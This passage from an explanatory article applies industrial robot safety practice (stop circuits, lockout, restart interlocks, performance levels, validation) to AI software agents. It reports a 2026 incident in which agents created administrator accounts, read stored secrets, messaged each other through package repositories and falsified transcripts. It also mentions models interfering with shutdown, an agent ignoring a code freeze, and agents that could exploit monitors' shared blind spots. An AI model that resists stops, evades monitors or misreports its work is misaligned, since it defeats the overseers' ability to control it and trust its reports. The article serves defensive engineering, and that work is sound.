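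The gate also cannot recall an action it has released. In some payments, the shop first reserves the customer's money and then collects it. If the gate lets the reservation through and someone stops the agent before the collection, the money stays reserved until another program cancels the reservation. SoundGate therefore makes a stop reliable but does not bring the job into a safe state, so a company still needs something like the deployment program that restores the old version.

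### Stops that companies are building

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single switch can turn off a large AI system, because the system runs on many computers. Companies are instead building tools that halt particular agents and cut off what those agents need.

OpenAI is developing tools that find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. Staff could then choose the span of a stop, halting every agent working on ExploitGym, for example, or every agent of one type regardless of task. A reliable way to select every matching agent might also have caught the running version of the research model that OpenAI initially missed in July.

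OpenAI's planned automatic termination would work as a protective stop when paged staff do not respond. It would not have helped in June, when staff did respond and let the run continue. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may decide to pause or end an activity. In a factory, anyone who sees danger may press the emergency stop, and ISO's first edition asked designers to put the button within easy reach of people other than the operator. A company that runs agents should likewise let anyone on call stop them, and require formal authority only to restart them.

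An automatic stop also needs a reliable trigger. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time. A gate switch is much simpler, since it only has to detect whether the gate is open.

Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but customers should test that claim on their own systems. In a guide for businesses, TechTarget also describes circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when it exceeds a limit such as a spending cap, and quarantines, which suspend one piece of work so that staff can correct it and resume.

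The proposal closest to a power cut is for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, which the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, put forward in 2024. Withdrawing the authorisation would stop everything running on those chips, harmful or not. This would be very hard to evade from within software, but it would stop so much that people might hesitate to use it. Countries would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced AI chips.

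### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because a bare requirement to halt could lead to software versions of Digit's fall.

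This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, agreed to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Many software agents will fall outside the requirement. The bug-fixing agent, for example, is not in itself a high-risk use. Article 14 also does not specify how quickly a system has to stop, how much a button should stop or what counts as a safe state. The robot standards require designers to answer these questions for each machine, and a company could answer them for its agents without waiting for the law.

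### A stop that the agent cannot prevent

In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A robot's stop circuit has never had to allow for a machine that works around it, because a robot arm cannot rewire the stop button or persuade someone not to press it. Engineers design the circuit to survive wear, broken wires and human error, none of which adapts to the circuit's defences. They can also design it so that many faults stop the machine. For example, some machines have an emergency stop rope along their length, and the 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard required the machine to stop if the rope broke.

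A software agent may be able to do either, so an independent stop needs more than a separate circuit. First, it must work without the model's cooperation. Telling the agent to stop only gives it another instruction, which it can ignore, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. TechTarget advises companies to keep the switch outside the harness as well, on a separate system.

The agent must also be unable to change that system. This is hard to ensure because a coding agent's job is to change software. If the stop runs on a server that the agent administers, the agent could disable it by accident while removing programs that look unnecessary. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they could have disabled a stop that ran only on that cluster. The stop needs its own computer, its own credentials and an administrator whose account no agent can use.

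The people and programs that trigger the stop also need information that is independent of the agent. If they rely on the agent's account of its work, an incorrect report can prevent a stop without the agent touching the switch. Network records and logs from the services the agent uses are better evidence, provided the agent cannot edit them.

Finally, an agent that loses contact with its stop should not be free to continue. TechTarget recommends that it switch to a locked or limited mode. Digit's fall shows why that mode should be chosen carefully. An agent that only fixes bugs can stop, but one that controls a building's heating in winter should hand control to an ordinary thermostat.

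Many agents stop when told to, so TechTarget also overstates the case when it says an agent will ignore a kill command whenever it has the option. Khan separates two problems that TechTarget conflates: whether an agent has a reason to resist a stop, and whether the software around it halts its actions when someone orders one. Even a fully cooperative agent could send the announcement email during an approval pause, because the framework would already have passed it on. Training models not to resist is worthwhile, but it does not fix the framework.

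For the bug-fixing agent, the company could put one stop button on the network gateway, which the agent has no rights to change. Pressing it would block the agent's connections, cancel its credentials and end every process in its sandbox. It would also make the deployment program restore the test server if a deployment was under way. Anyone on the team could press it, and they would lose at most one unfinished bug fix.

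## Keeping it stopped and restarting it

After someone stops the bug-fixing agent, a scheduled job or a colleague could start it again while a developer is still repairing the test server. Robot engineers guard against unexpected restarts with a *restart interlock*, which keeps a stopped machine still until someone deliberately restarts it, and with lockout, which cuts off the machine's energy while people work on it.

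### Restart interlocks and resets

Removing the cause of a stop should not set a robot moving. Under ISO's emergency stop standard, releasing the button only permits a restart. In the cells that OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) describes, an operator who has closed the gate must also use a switch outside the fence to restart the robot. Under the same guidelines, which OSHA has since archived, a robot must not restart by itself when power returns after an outage.

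Whoever resets the machine must be able to see that nobody is in the way. The guidelines therefore put the main control panel outside the robot's reach but in sight of the robot. In a large cell, a person may still be out of view behind a pallet. A 2025 draft ISO standard lists several measures for this, including a control that blocks the reset, a warning before the machine starts, and two resets within a time limit. For example, a worker might check the cell, press a button at the far end, and then have 20 seconds to walk out and press another.

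According to OSHA, a robot may resume automatically only if sensors keep confirming that the space is empty. A gate switch can't confirm this, because it detects that the gate has closed but not whether anyone is still inside.

In one of OSHA's example accidents, wiping a dirty light-beam sensor restarted a robot that had no restart interlock. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout among the possible causes. It allows servicing in automatic mode only if a safeguard stops the robot and prevents a restart.

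A software agent can resume in the same way. Suppose the bug-fixing agent is waiting because it can't connect to the test database. An engineer repairs the connection and starts correcting damaged records. The agent then reconnects and changes the same records. Many servers also run a supervisor program that restarts anything that stops, which is useful for a website but wrong for an agent that someone has stopped on purpose.

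The company can build a restart interlock by recording each stop on a system the agent can't change. The network gateway would then refuse the agent's connections until a person clears the record. Clearing the record should not start the agent. Before clearing it, the person should be able to see the agent's pending jobs, the state of the test server and the names of anyone working on that server.

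### Lockout and tagout

In the accident where a colleague tripped the power switch during servicing, a restart interlock could have kept the arm still even without a lock on the switch. OSHA lists the lack of an interlock and the lack of a lock as possible causes, along with a switch that was in the wrong place or too easy to operate.

The US rules for lockout are in 29 CFR 1910.147, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019). They require these steps in order:

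1. Find out what kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control them.
2. Shut the machine down in the normal way.
3. Isolate it from every energy source, for example by opening a main switch or closing a valve.
4. Attach a lock or tag to each isolating device.
5. Release or restrain stored energy, such as compressed air, a tensioned spring or a raised load.
6. Verify that the machine is isolated before work begins, usually by trying to start it.

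Each worker normally attaches a personal lock, which only that worker may remove. A tag is a written warning not to operate the switch. The U.S. Department of Labor says tags protect workers less than locks do because tags are easier to remove. A message asking colleagues not to restart an agent is like a tag, since it warns them but doesn't prevent a restart.

An ordinary off button does not count as isolation, because it acts through the machine's control circuit, which can fail. The law firm Jackson Lewis argues that advanced robots have made the lockout rule impractical in many workplaces, and in 2019 OSHA asked for information about control-circuit devices. But the strict rule suits software agents, because an off switch in an agent's own settings can fail along with the agent.

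Stored energy can injure someone after a machine has stopped. In one accident described in the 1987 guidelines, an operator was troubleshooting a metal-plating robot and triggered its emergency stop, which delayed the release of compressed air. When the operator activated the return mode, the arm moved suddenly and jammed the operator's thumb against a structural part. If stored energy could build up again, the lockout rule requires workers to keep checking until they finish the work or the danger has passed.

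OSHA exempts minor, routine work during normal production from lockout if other measures protect the worker effectively. In OSHA's training case *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, unjamming a robot arm did not qualify because it took place outside normal production and without such protection. Pausing an agent to ask a question is like the work OSHA exempts, so the developer needs only the restart interlock. Lockout is needed when repairing the agent or something it has damaged, and whenever the agent has gone beyond its limits.

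### What can restart an agent's work

An agent's main energy source is its credentials, since it can do little to other systems without them. Its stored energy is anything that could continue or restart its work after its process has ended.

| What may remain | How the work could continue | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Another process uses them | Cancel them at every service that accepts them |
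| Queued and scheduled jobs | They run later without the agent | Cancel them and turn off whatever creates them |
| Child agents | They carry on after the parent stops | Stop them and cancel their credentials too |
| Saved memory | A new session takes up the old plan | Move it to storage that agents can't read |
| Accounts and keys the agent created | They work after the original credentials stop working | Remove the accounts and replace the keys |
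| Copies of the model | Another team runs the same model elsewhere | Find them and block them from running |

An agent's notes can be as important as its credentials. Greenblatt found that the agent that started the main message board in July shared its research with a second agent, which succeeded it and went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after the handover would not have ended its plan.

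### A lockout procedure for the bug-fixing agent

The team can adapt the six steps of the lockout rule, with a check after each one. One developer should be in charge throughout.

| Step | What the developer does | Check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Lists the agent's credentials, jobs, child agents, memory, accounts and model from company records | A colleague compares the list with the gateway's logs and finds nothing missing |
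| 2. Shut down | Presses the stop button and tells the team | The gateway shows no traffic from the sandbox, and the deployment program has finished restoring the test server |
| 3. Isolate | Cancels the credentials and turns off the trigger that starts the agent when a bug report arrives | Every service refuses the old credentials when the developer tries them from another computer |
| 4. Lock | Sets a block at the gateway that only this developer can lift; anyone else doing repairs adds their own | A colleague tries to lift the block and can't |
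| 5. Release what is stored | Copies the evidence, then cancels jobs, ends child agents, removes accounts and puts the memory out of reach | A search of each service finds nothing else that the agent created |
| 6. Verify | Files a harmless bug report, which would normally start the agent | Nothing starts, and the developer repeats the test during a long repair |

If a check fails, the developer should not begin the repair. The colleague's attempt in step 4 is worth the effort because a block that any administrator can lift protects no better than a tag.

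Copying the evidence before deleting anything also matters. In July, agents had stored files in a user's account at another company. OpenAI preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

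### How OpenAI shut its agents down

OpenAI's response to the alert of 19 July 2026 included most of these steps, on a much larger scale.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 package repositories they had used for messages |
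| 23 July | Staff had reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) with the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | It found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shut it down |

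The first step took more than five and a half hours from the alert at 12:03 UTC. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. Responders deleted that account early the next morning.

Blocking ExploitGym worked as a lock because it prevented a colleague from relaunching the test by mistake, but it did not stop the same models from running in other work. Over the following days, OpenAI widened the shutdown from one test to a family of models. A team following the lockout rule would have started by trying to list everything that ran those models. This is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI had no sign on 19 July that the alert was connected to Hugging Face.

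The sequence also shows why a report of a shutdown is not enough. OpenAI says the checkpoint it found on 29 July had little traffic, so a search for heavy use could easily have missed it. Searching the computing clusters for any process that had loaded the models' weights, however little it was doing, would be the equivalent of trying a machine's controls. OpenAI later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which makes an accidental restart less likely.

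Removing accounts was not enough either. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used a leftover key that let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Unless a company replaces such a key, any accounts it removes may soon reappear, much as stored energy can build up again in a machine after a worker releases it. Credentials can also outlast a long repair. The access tokens that agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year.

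Besides deleting what it found, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over and began rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage. A rebuild removes things that a search might miss, provided the new system does not copy them from the old one. But OpenAI could not rebuild other companies' systems, so it had to work with those companies to remove files and replace credentials.

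### An incomplete list of energy sources

Lockout can be applied to software agents with its steps in the same order. The difficulty is in listing what has to be shut off, because every later step depends on that list. An electrician can take a machine's energy sources from a drawing, which may be out of date, but the machine does not add new sources by itself. An agent with enough access can create an account, schedule a job or copy a key at any time, and a list the company made beforehand will not include these.

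The company therefore has to search for what the agent created, starting with the logs of the services the agent used rather than the agent's own record. Greenblatt found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts in the investigation, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

Limiting what an agent can create is easier than finding everything later. The bug-fixing agent does not need the right to create accounts, issue keys or schedule jobs. Each service can label whatever the agent does create with the run number and give it an expiry date. After a stop, a developer can discard the sandbox and build a new one. With these measures, the list for the bug-fixing agent can be nearly as reliable as an electrician's.

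An agent that has gained administrator rights may have been able to remove labels, extend expiry dates and edit logs, so the company should assume that its list is incomplete. The company can rebuild what it controls and keep alarms on the old credentials and accounts for months, so that any attempt to use them starts a new investigation.

### Before the restart

Before removing the locks from a machine, workers have to check that its parts are in place, that nobody has left tools inside and that everyone is clear. They also have to tell the affected employees. For an agent, the person authorising the restart should establish that:

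- someone has found out why the agent stopped and removed the cause, including any similar route to the same harm;
- the systems it changed are in a known condition, and nobody is still repairing them;
- the team has accounted for everything it found in the lockout, and the agent will receive new credentials;
- a person has reviewed the pending jobs and discarded any that are out of date;
- the stop button and the monitoring work;
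- everyone who set a block has agreed to lift it.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, as OpenAI's incomplete repairs before the 7 July restart showed. If the cause is the model's behaviour, there may be no part to replace, and the company may have to use another model or give the same one fewer tools and a tighter boundary. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should restart only where a repeat of the failure would do little harm.

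After the July incident, OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically approve even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests. It decides on each workload separately and sets conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It also plans to specify who may approve a restoration. This is slower than lifting one general ban, but it means that approving a harmless task does not also approve a dangerous one.

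The bug-fixing agent should start a new session rather than resume the old one, since some frameworks repeat actions when they resume. Its first task could be to fix, on a fresh copy of the code, a bug that the team has already fixed. A developer can then compare its changes with the team's fix before giving the agent access to the test server again.

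## Proving that the safeguards work

A correct trial fix shows that the bug-fixing agent can do its job again, but not that the gateway would block a connection to the live system or that the stop button would work. Robot engineers grade how reliable each safeguard has to be and then test the finished cell. Agent builders can copy most of the testing, but the grades depend on failure rates, which are hard to estimate for an opponent that adapts.

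### Performance levels

A *safety function* is a control system function whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as stopping the arm when someone opens the gate. A sensor detects the open gate, a logic unit processes the signal, and a relay or similar device cuts the power. ISO 13849-1, the standard for these parts, grades the whole chain with a *performance level* from a to e. The German accident insurers' research institute (IFA, 2017) gives the permitted rate of dangerous failures for each level. The last column converts these rates into years for a machine that runs day and night.

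| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A failure counts as dangerous only if it stops the safety function from protecting people. A fault that halts the arm unnecessarily doesn't count, because it costs money but hurts nobody.

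The failure rates make more sense for many machines together, because no relay lasts a thousand years. If 1,000 robot cells each run 4,000 hours a year, and each has a gate function at the weak end of level d, about four of those functions will fail dangerously every year.

The risk assessment determines which level a function needs. IFA gives the example of a machine that cuts stacks of paper. The knife can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it falls too fast to avoid, so the safety functions need level e.

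### Two channels and regular tests

The operator of the paper cutter has to press two buttons, which keeps both hands away from the knife. Two separate channels process the signals, one through a microcontroller and the other through a custom chip. Each channel depends on seven parts, and IFA adds up their failure rates to find the average time until the channel fails dangerously:

1/*T* = 4/232 + 1/806 + 2/150, so *T* = 31.4 years

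A single channel of this quality would fail about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is in the range for level b. Using two channels that check each other lowers the rate to 9.7 × 10⁻⁸, or level e, making a dangerous failure about 37 times less likely.

The checks matter because one channel can fail unnoticed, and the machine then runs normally on the other until that fails too. In the paper cutter, automatic tests detect 98.6% of dangerous failures, a share known as the *diagnostic coverage*.

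Tests also have to be frequent enough. If a machine has one channel and a separate device that tests it, IFA considers it sufficient to run 100 tests for each time the safety function is needed. Some parts fail from disuse. For example, fine dirt can settle in a hydraulic valve that stays in one position and make it stick. IFA prefers automatic tests because people under pressure often skip manual ones.

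ISO sorts these designs into categories. Categories B and 1 rely on good parts in a single channel, and category 2 adds regular tests. A category 3 design keeps protecting people after any single fault, and a category 4 design also does so when undetected faults accumulate.

### When one cause disables both channels

Two channels are little better than one if the same event disables both. IFA gives the example of a voltage surge in the power supply of two ordinary controllers, which makes both fail together. Engineers describe this with a *beta factor*, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that affect both channels. At 10% or more, the second channel adds almost no benefit. IFA treats 2% as acceptable.

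Designers can rarely measure the beta factor, so ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of eight precautions worth 100 points in total, and a design needs at least 65. For example, using a different technology in each channel is worth 20 points, and separating the channels' signal paths is worth 15. A precaution that is only partly in place earns no points.

The rates cover only random faults, such as a worn contact. *Systematic* faults come from mistakes in the specification, the design, the software or the way people use the machine, and they remain until someone corrects them. A gate switch wired to the wrong input will fail every time, however good its parts are. ISO 13849-1 requires designers to prevent such mistakes through reviews, coding rules, tests and good records.

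### What the robot standard requires

The 2011 edition of the robot standard required a robot's safety functions to reach level d with a category 3 design, or an equivalent on a second scale called safety integrity levels. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition also accepts a level d function if its dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which allows a single channel with good testing. An engineer writing in ELE Times had objected to compulsory redundancy because modern electronics can be more reliable than older mechanical parts, and because systematic faults are the greater concern in complex technology.

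The weak Class I robots now need only level b. To qualify, a robot's moving parts must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, move no faster than 250 millimetres per second and press with no more than 50 newtons. These have to be limits of the machine itself, so a strong arm with a software speed limit doesn't count.

The new edition also names many more safety functions. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 in Part 1, compared with a few in 2011. Part 2 gives each function a default level, and designers must justify any other level with a fuller risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the default is d for a protective stop and for the speed limit in manual mode, but only c for an emergency stop, which suits its role as a backup.

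Integrators have to watch for parts that limit the reliability of a whole safety function. Ferraro and colleagues describe a stop function that depends on a level b robot and a level c gripper. If the integrator knows only the levels and not the failure rates, the function can be rated no higher than b. Similarly, if only a monitor can trigger an agent's stop, the stop is no more reliable than the monitor, however well built it is. The company can improve it by adding other triggers, such as a spending cap or a button that staff can press.

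### Validating the finished cell

*Validation* means checking that the finished safeguards do what the risk assessment requires. IFA recommends that people who did not design the safeguards do this, and that they be more independent of the designers at higher performance levels. They should write the validation plan early, ideally alongside the specification, so that the designers can still correct any problems the tests reveal.

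In the box-stacking cell, an inspector would look for gaps in the fence and any way in besides the gate. They would then open the gate while the arm is carrying its heaviest box at full speed, and time how long it takes to stop. Part 1 of the ISO standard has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

If the arm brakes more slowly than expected, the safe distance increases. In the earlier example of a person walking towards the arm, the safe distance was 1.25 metres if the arm took 0.4 seconds to brake. Suppose the inspector measures 0.6 seconds instead. The person walks 1.12 metres before the arm stops, and the arm travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.30 metres while braking. Adding the same 0.15 metres for allowances gives a safe distance of 1.67 metres, so the integrator has to move the scanner's boundary or slow the arm.

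The inspector should also cause faults on purpose. If the inspector disconnects one channel of the gate switch, the other should still stop the arm, and the controller should report the fault. IFA adds tests with unexpected inputs and wrong operating steps, because people will eventually cause both.

Part 2 requires checks of the guards, the settings of the safety functions and, where people may touch the robot, the contact limits. Testers check the contact limits with the force-measuring device described earlier. Many robot controllers calculate a *checksum* of the settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters a speed limit or a boundary. The inspector records it at acceptance, and a technician can later compare it with the current one in seconds. A match shows that nobody has changed the settings since acceptance, but they may have been wrong from the start.

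Changes to the cell require new tests. The 2025 standard requires manufacturers to tell integrators which tests to repeat after someone replaces a part or adds an option that could affect a safety function. But in a draft standard on validation, ISO (2026) says integrators don't have to recheck the inside of an already validated subsystem, only what affects its connection to the rest of the system. For a ready-made safety controller, for example, they check how its inputs are set up.

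### Rules and judgements

An agent has two kinds of safeguards, which need different evidence. Network rules, permission checks and spending caps are *deterministic*, meaning the same request under the same settings gets the same answer. A model that reviews another model's actions is *statistical*. It judges each case, and testers can only estimate how often it is wrong.

A company can test many deterministic safeguards almost completely. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has three credentials, and the company has 20 services that each accept four kinds of request. A script could try all 240 combinations in a few minutes. The requests that succeed should match the list of what the agent is allowed to do. Any unexpected success is a fault to correct, so the company doesn't need to estimate a failure rate.

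These safeguards do not wear out, but they can contain systematic faults, such as a forgotten exception, a rule that someone changed for a repair, or the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. A firewall that failed less often would not have prevented any of these. The failures Khan found in agent frameworks were also systematic, since the same program structure produced them repeatedly.

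Proving that a statistical safeguard works takes many test cases. If a monitor catches all of 300 dangerous actions, the company can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such actions. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 actions without a miss. Robot engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure to prove by testing alone that a system meets the minimum for level d, so they add up the known failure rates of its parts instead. A language model has no list of parts with known failure rates, so testers have to measure the failure rate of the whole model.

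The measured rate also applies only to actions like those in the test. A monitor that does well on file deletions may do badly on changes to a build script.

| Safeguard for the bug-fixing agent | Kind | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that blocks the live system | Deterministic | Attempts from inside the sandbox to reach every service, all blocked except those on the list |
| Credential limited to one project | Deterministic | Every type of request tried on other projects and refused |
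| Cap of 100 changed records per task | Deterministic | Attempts to change 101 records, with one command and with many |
| Stop button | Deterministic, if it does not rely on the agent | A timed rehearsal during a deployment |
| Reviewer model | Statistical | Share of dangerous actions missed and harmless ones blocked, for each type of action |

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

In published tests, monitoring models miss a substantial share of dangerous actions. One remedy is to add a second monitor and block any action that either one flags. This helps less if both monitors tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

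Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of command that neither has learned to recognise. Those misses make up 2% of all dangerous actions, and both monitors miss every one of them. Each also misses another 8% for reasons of its own. The share that gets past both is therefore about

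0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.026, or 2.6%

The table extends the calculation to other amounts of overlap and to a third monitor of the same quality.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Get past two monitors | Get past three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Once a fifth of the misses have a common cause, a third monitor barely helps, and the company would do better to find that cause. If it doesn't know how much the monitors' mistakes overlap, it can safely claim only that the pair miss at most 10% of dangerous actions, the same as one monitor alone. To measure the overlap, it has to run both monitors on the same dangerous actions and count how many get past both.

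*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* also avoids assuming independence, but for layers that check different things and must all work. If each of three layers fails at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, however their failures are related. The paper leaves open two problems that also affect monitors. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, which makes failure rates harder to estimate, and conditions after deployment drift from test conditions.

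A rough comparison using the robot scale shows a large gap in reliability between the two fields. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action once in every 1,000 hours of work and 2.6% of attempts get past both monitors. An attempt would succeed about every 38,000 hours, a rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls within level a. With 1,000 such agents running, an attempt would succeed about every 38 hours. The monitors are still worth having, but they should not be the only protection for anything that would need level d in a factory.

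The checklist robot engineers use for common causes of failure suggests ways to reduce the overlap. Its points were set for machines, and nobody has worked out how many points each precaution should get for monitors, so the list is more useful for finding gaps than for scoring.

| Precaution in a machine | Points | Possible counterpart for two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from dirt or electrical interference | 25 | Neither monitor reads web pages or other text an attacker could have written |
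| Different technology or design | 20 | Models from different developers, or a model and a fixed rule |
| Separate signal paths | 15 | Separate computers, credentials and administrators |
| Protection from overload | 15 | A limit on the length and number of requests, and a block on any action a monitor has not answered |
| Protection from harsh surroundings | 10 | Tests on the programming languages and tasks the agent will meet |
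| Well-tried parts | 5 | Software with a long record in similar work |
| Analysis of what could fail together | 5 | A review of every case that both monitors missed |
| Training for designers and maintenance staff | 5 | The same |

The precaution worth the most points is also the hardest to apply to software agents. A monitor has to read the action it is checking, which the agent wrote, so it always takes in some text from a possible opponent. Using two different language models may also help less than it seems, because their developers may have trained them on much of the same material. A model and a fixed rule are more likely to make different mistakes. An exception that two network layers share, like OpenAI's package service, is also a common cause, since it can make both layers fail at once.

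### Faults that look for the weak point

Judging a safeguard by its failure rate assumes that nothing is trying to make it fail. When a relay wears out, it is a matter of chance whether anyone is standing near the robot arm. But a capable software agent, or an attacker who controls one, may search for the case that the safeguard handles worst.

Suppose 2% of the dangerous actions in a test belong to a type that both monitors always miss. An agent that ignored the monitors would choose this type about once in 50 attempts, but an agent that noticed which requests got through could use it every time. The 2% figure would be accurate for the test but almost useless for predicting how often the second agent would get past the monitors. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would only measure the 2% more precisely.

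This is the main reason performance levels can't be applied unchanged to statistical safeguards. A company that advertised a "level d" monitor would be claiming a failure rate that holds only while nothing is trying to get past the monitor.

Robot engineers have some experience with people who work against a safeguard. IFA counts defeating a safeguard among the kinds of misuse that designers have to foresee. Designers have to make tampering difficult and remove the reason for it, but they don't have to estimate how many times an hour a worker will tape down a switch. Design rules for systematic faults don't depend on a rate either.

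Several of the safety engineer's methods still help against an agent that searches for weaknesses. In fault-tolerant design, engineers work out what happens if a given safeguard fails, whatever the cause. If the reviewer model approves something terrible, the sandbox and the narrow credential should still limit the damage. If the safeguards are independent, the agent has to find several different weaknesses without setting off an alarm. A deterministic safeguard with few exceptions gives the agent less to search through.

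*Adversarial testing*, in which people or other models try to get past the safeguards, can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that none is left. It is the counterpart of disconnecting a wire to see whether the arm still stops. An engineer can work from a list of known faults for a switch or a valve, but no such list covers everything an agent might try. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* argues that this is why testing alone can't provide systematic assurance.

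The company should report the result in those terms. "Four testers and a current model spent 200 hours and found no way to reach the live system" is more honest than a percentage. Readers can also see from it that the result will be out of date when a more capable model appears.

### AI inside a safety function

A language model that helps decide whether an agent may act is serving as a safety function. A 2024 technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, covers AI in this role. It also covers AI that helps engineers develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI.

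ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. These classes are unrelated to the Class I and II robots in ISO 10218. A small model with few inputs, whose behaviour engineers can examine in full, might belong in Class I. A large language model that reviews open-ended requests seems closer to Class III, at least if it is the only protection against a serious harm.

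The report also distinguishes uses of AI by how much depends on it. In some uses, the AI only provides extra protection, and the remaining risk would still be acceptable if it failed. The bug-fixing agent's reviewer model has this role. The designs the report discusses include a simpler supervisor that keeps an AI system within fixed limits and a switch to a backup that does not use AI.

A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Buyers could put the requirements in a contract, but the requirements still could not provide a failure rate for an opponent that adapts.

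### Slow standards and fast agents

Fourteen years passed between the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot standard. The revision took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Complaints about the old redundancy rule suggest that this was slow even for robots, although the physics of robot arms did not change in that time.

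Agents change much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in its 2025 study. At the newer pace, the length grows about tenfold in a year.

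METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the figure does not measure how much better agents are getting at escaping from sandboxes. But the two skills are probably related, given OpenAI's finding about sandbox probing by models that work for longer. A company that tests its safeguards once a year should therefore expect a considerably more capable agent each time.

Standards for agents are at an early stage. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on security and on how agents identify themselves to other systems. NIST has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Auditors can certify an organisation against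 it, but the certificate covers the organisation's procedures rather than the gateway around a particular agent.

None of this work yet gives buyers an agreed scale like the one from a to e. A useful agent standard would probably have to leave out anything tied to current models, such as a list of dangerous commands or an acceptable score on one test. It could specify which questions a company must answer, how independent the checkers must be, and which changes require a new check, all of which have aged well in the robot standards.

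### When to test the bug-fixing agent again

Some tests can run all the time. A program outside the sandbox could use a copy of the agent's credential to request a connection to the live system and confirm that the gateway refuses. If the company expects the agent to request such a connection about once a month, IFA's rule of thumb suggests about 100 tests a month, or roughly three a day. The company could also add known dangerous actions to the reviewer model's queue, with no tool attached that could carry them out, and check whether the share the reviewer catches is falling.

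A checksum would cover the rest of the configuration. Before each task, a program that the agent can't change would calculate it from the model's version, the prompt, the list of tools, the permissions, the gateway rules and the reviewer's version. If the checksum differed from the validated one, the agent would not start. The company also has to fix the exact model version with its provider, because otherwise the model could change under the same name.

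When something does change, the company can limit the new tests to what the change affects.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | It can't find a way past the boundary, and the reviewer recognises its dangerous actions | Adversarial tests and the reviewer's miss rate |
| New tool or wider credential | The list of what the agent can reach is complete | The affected rows of the risk assessment, and all permission tests |
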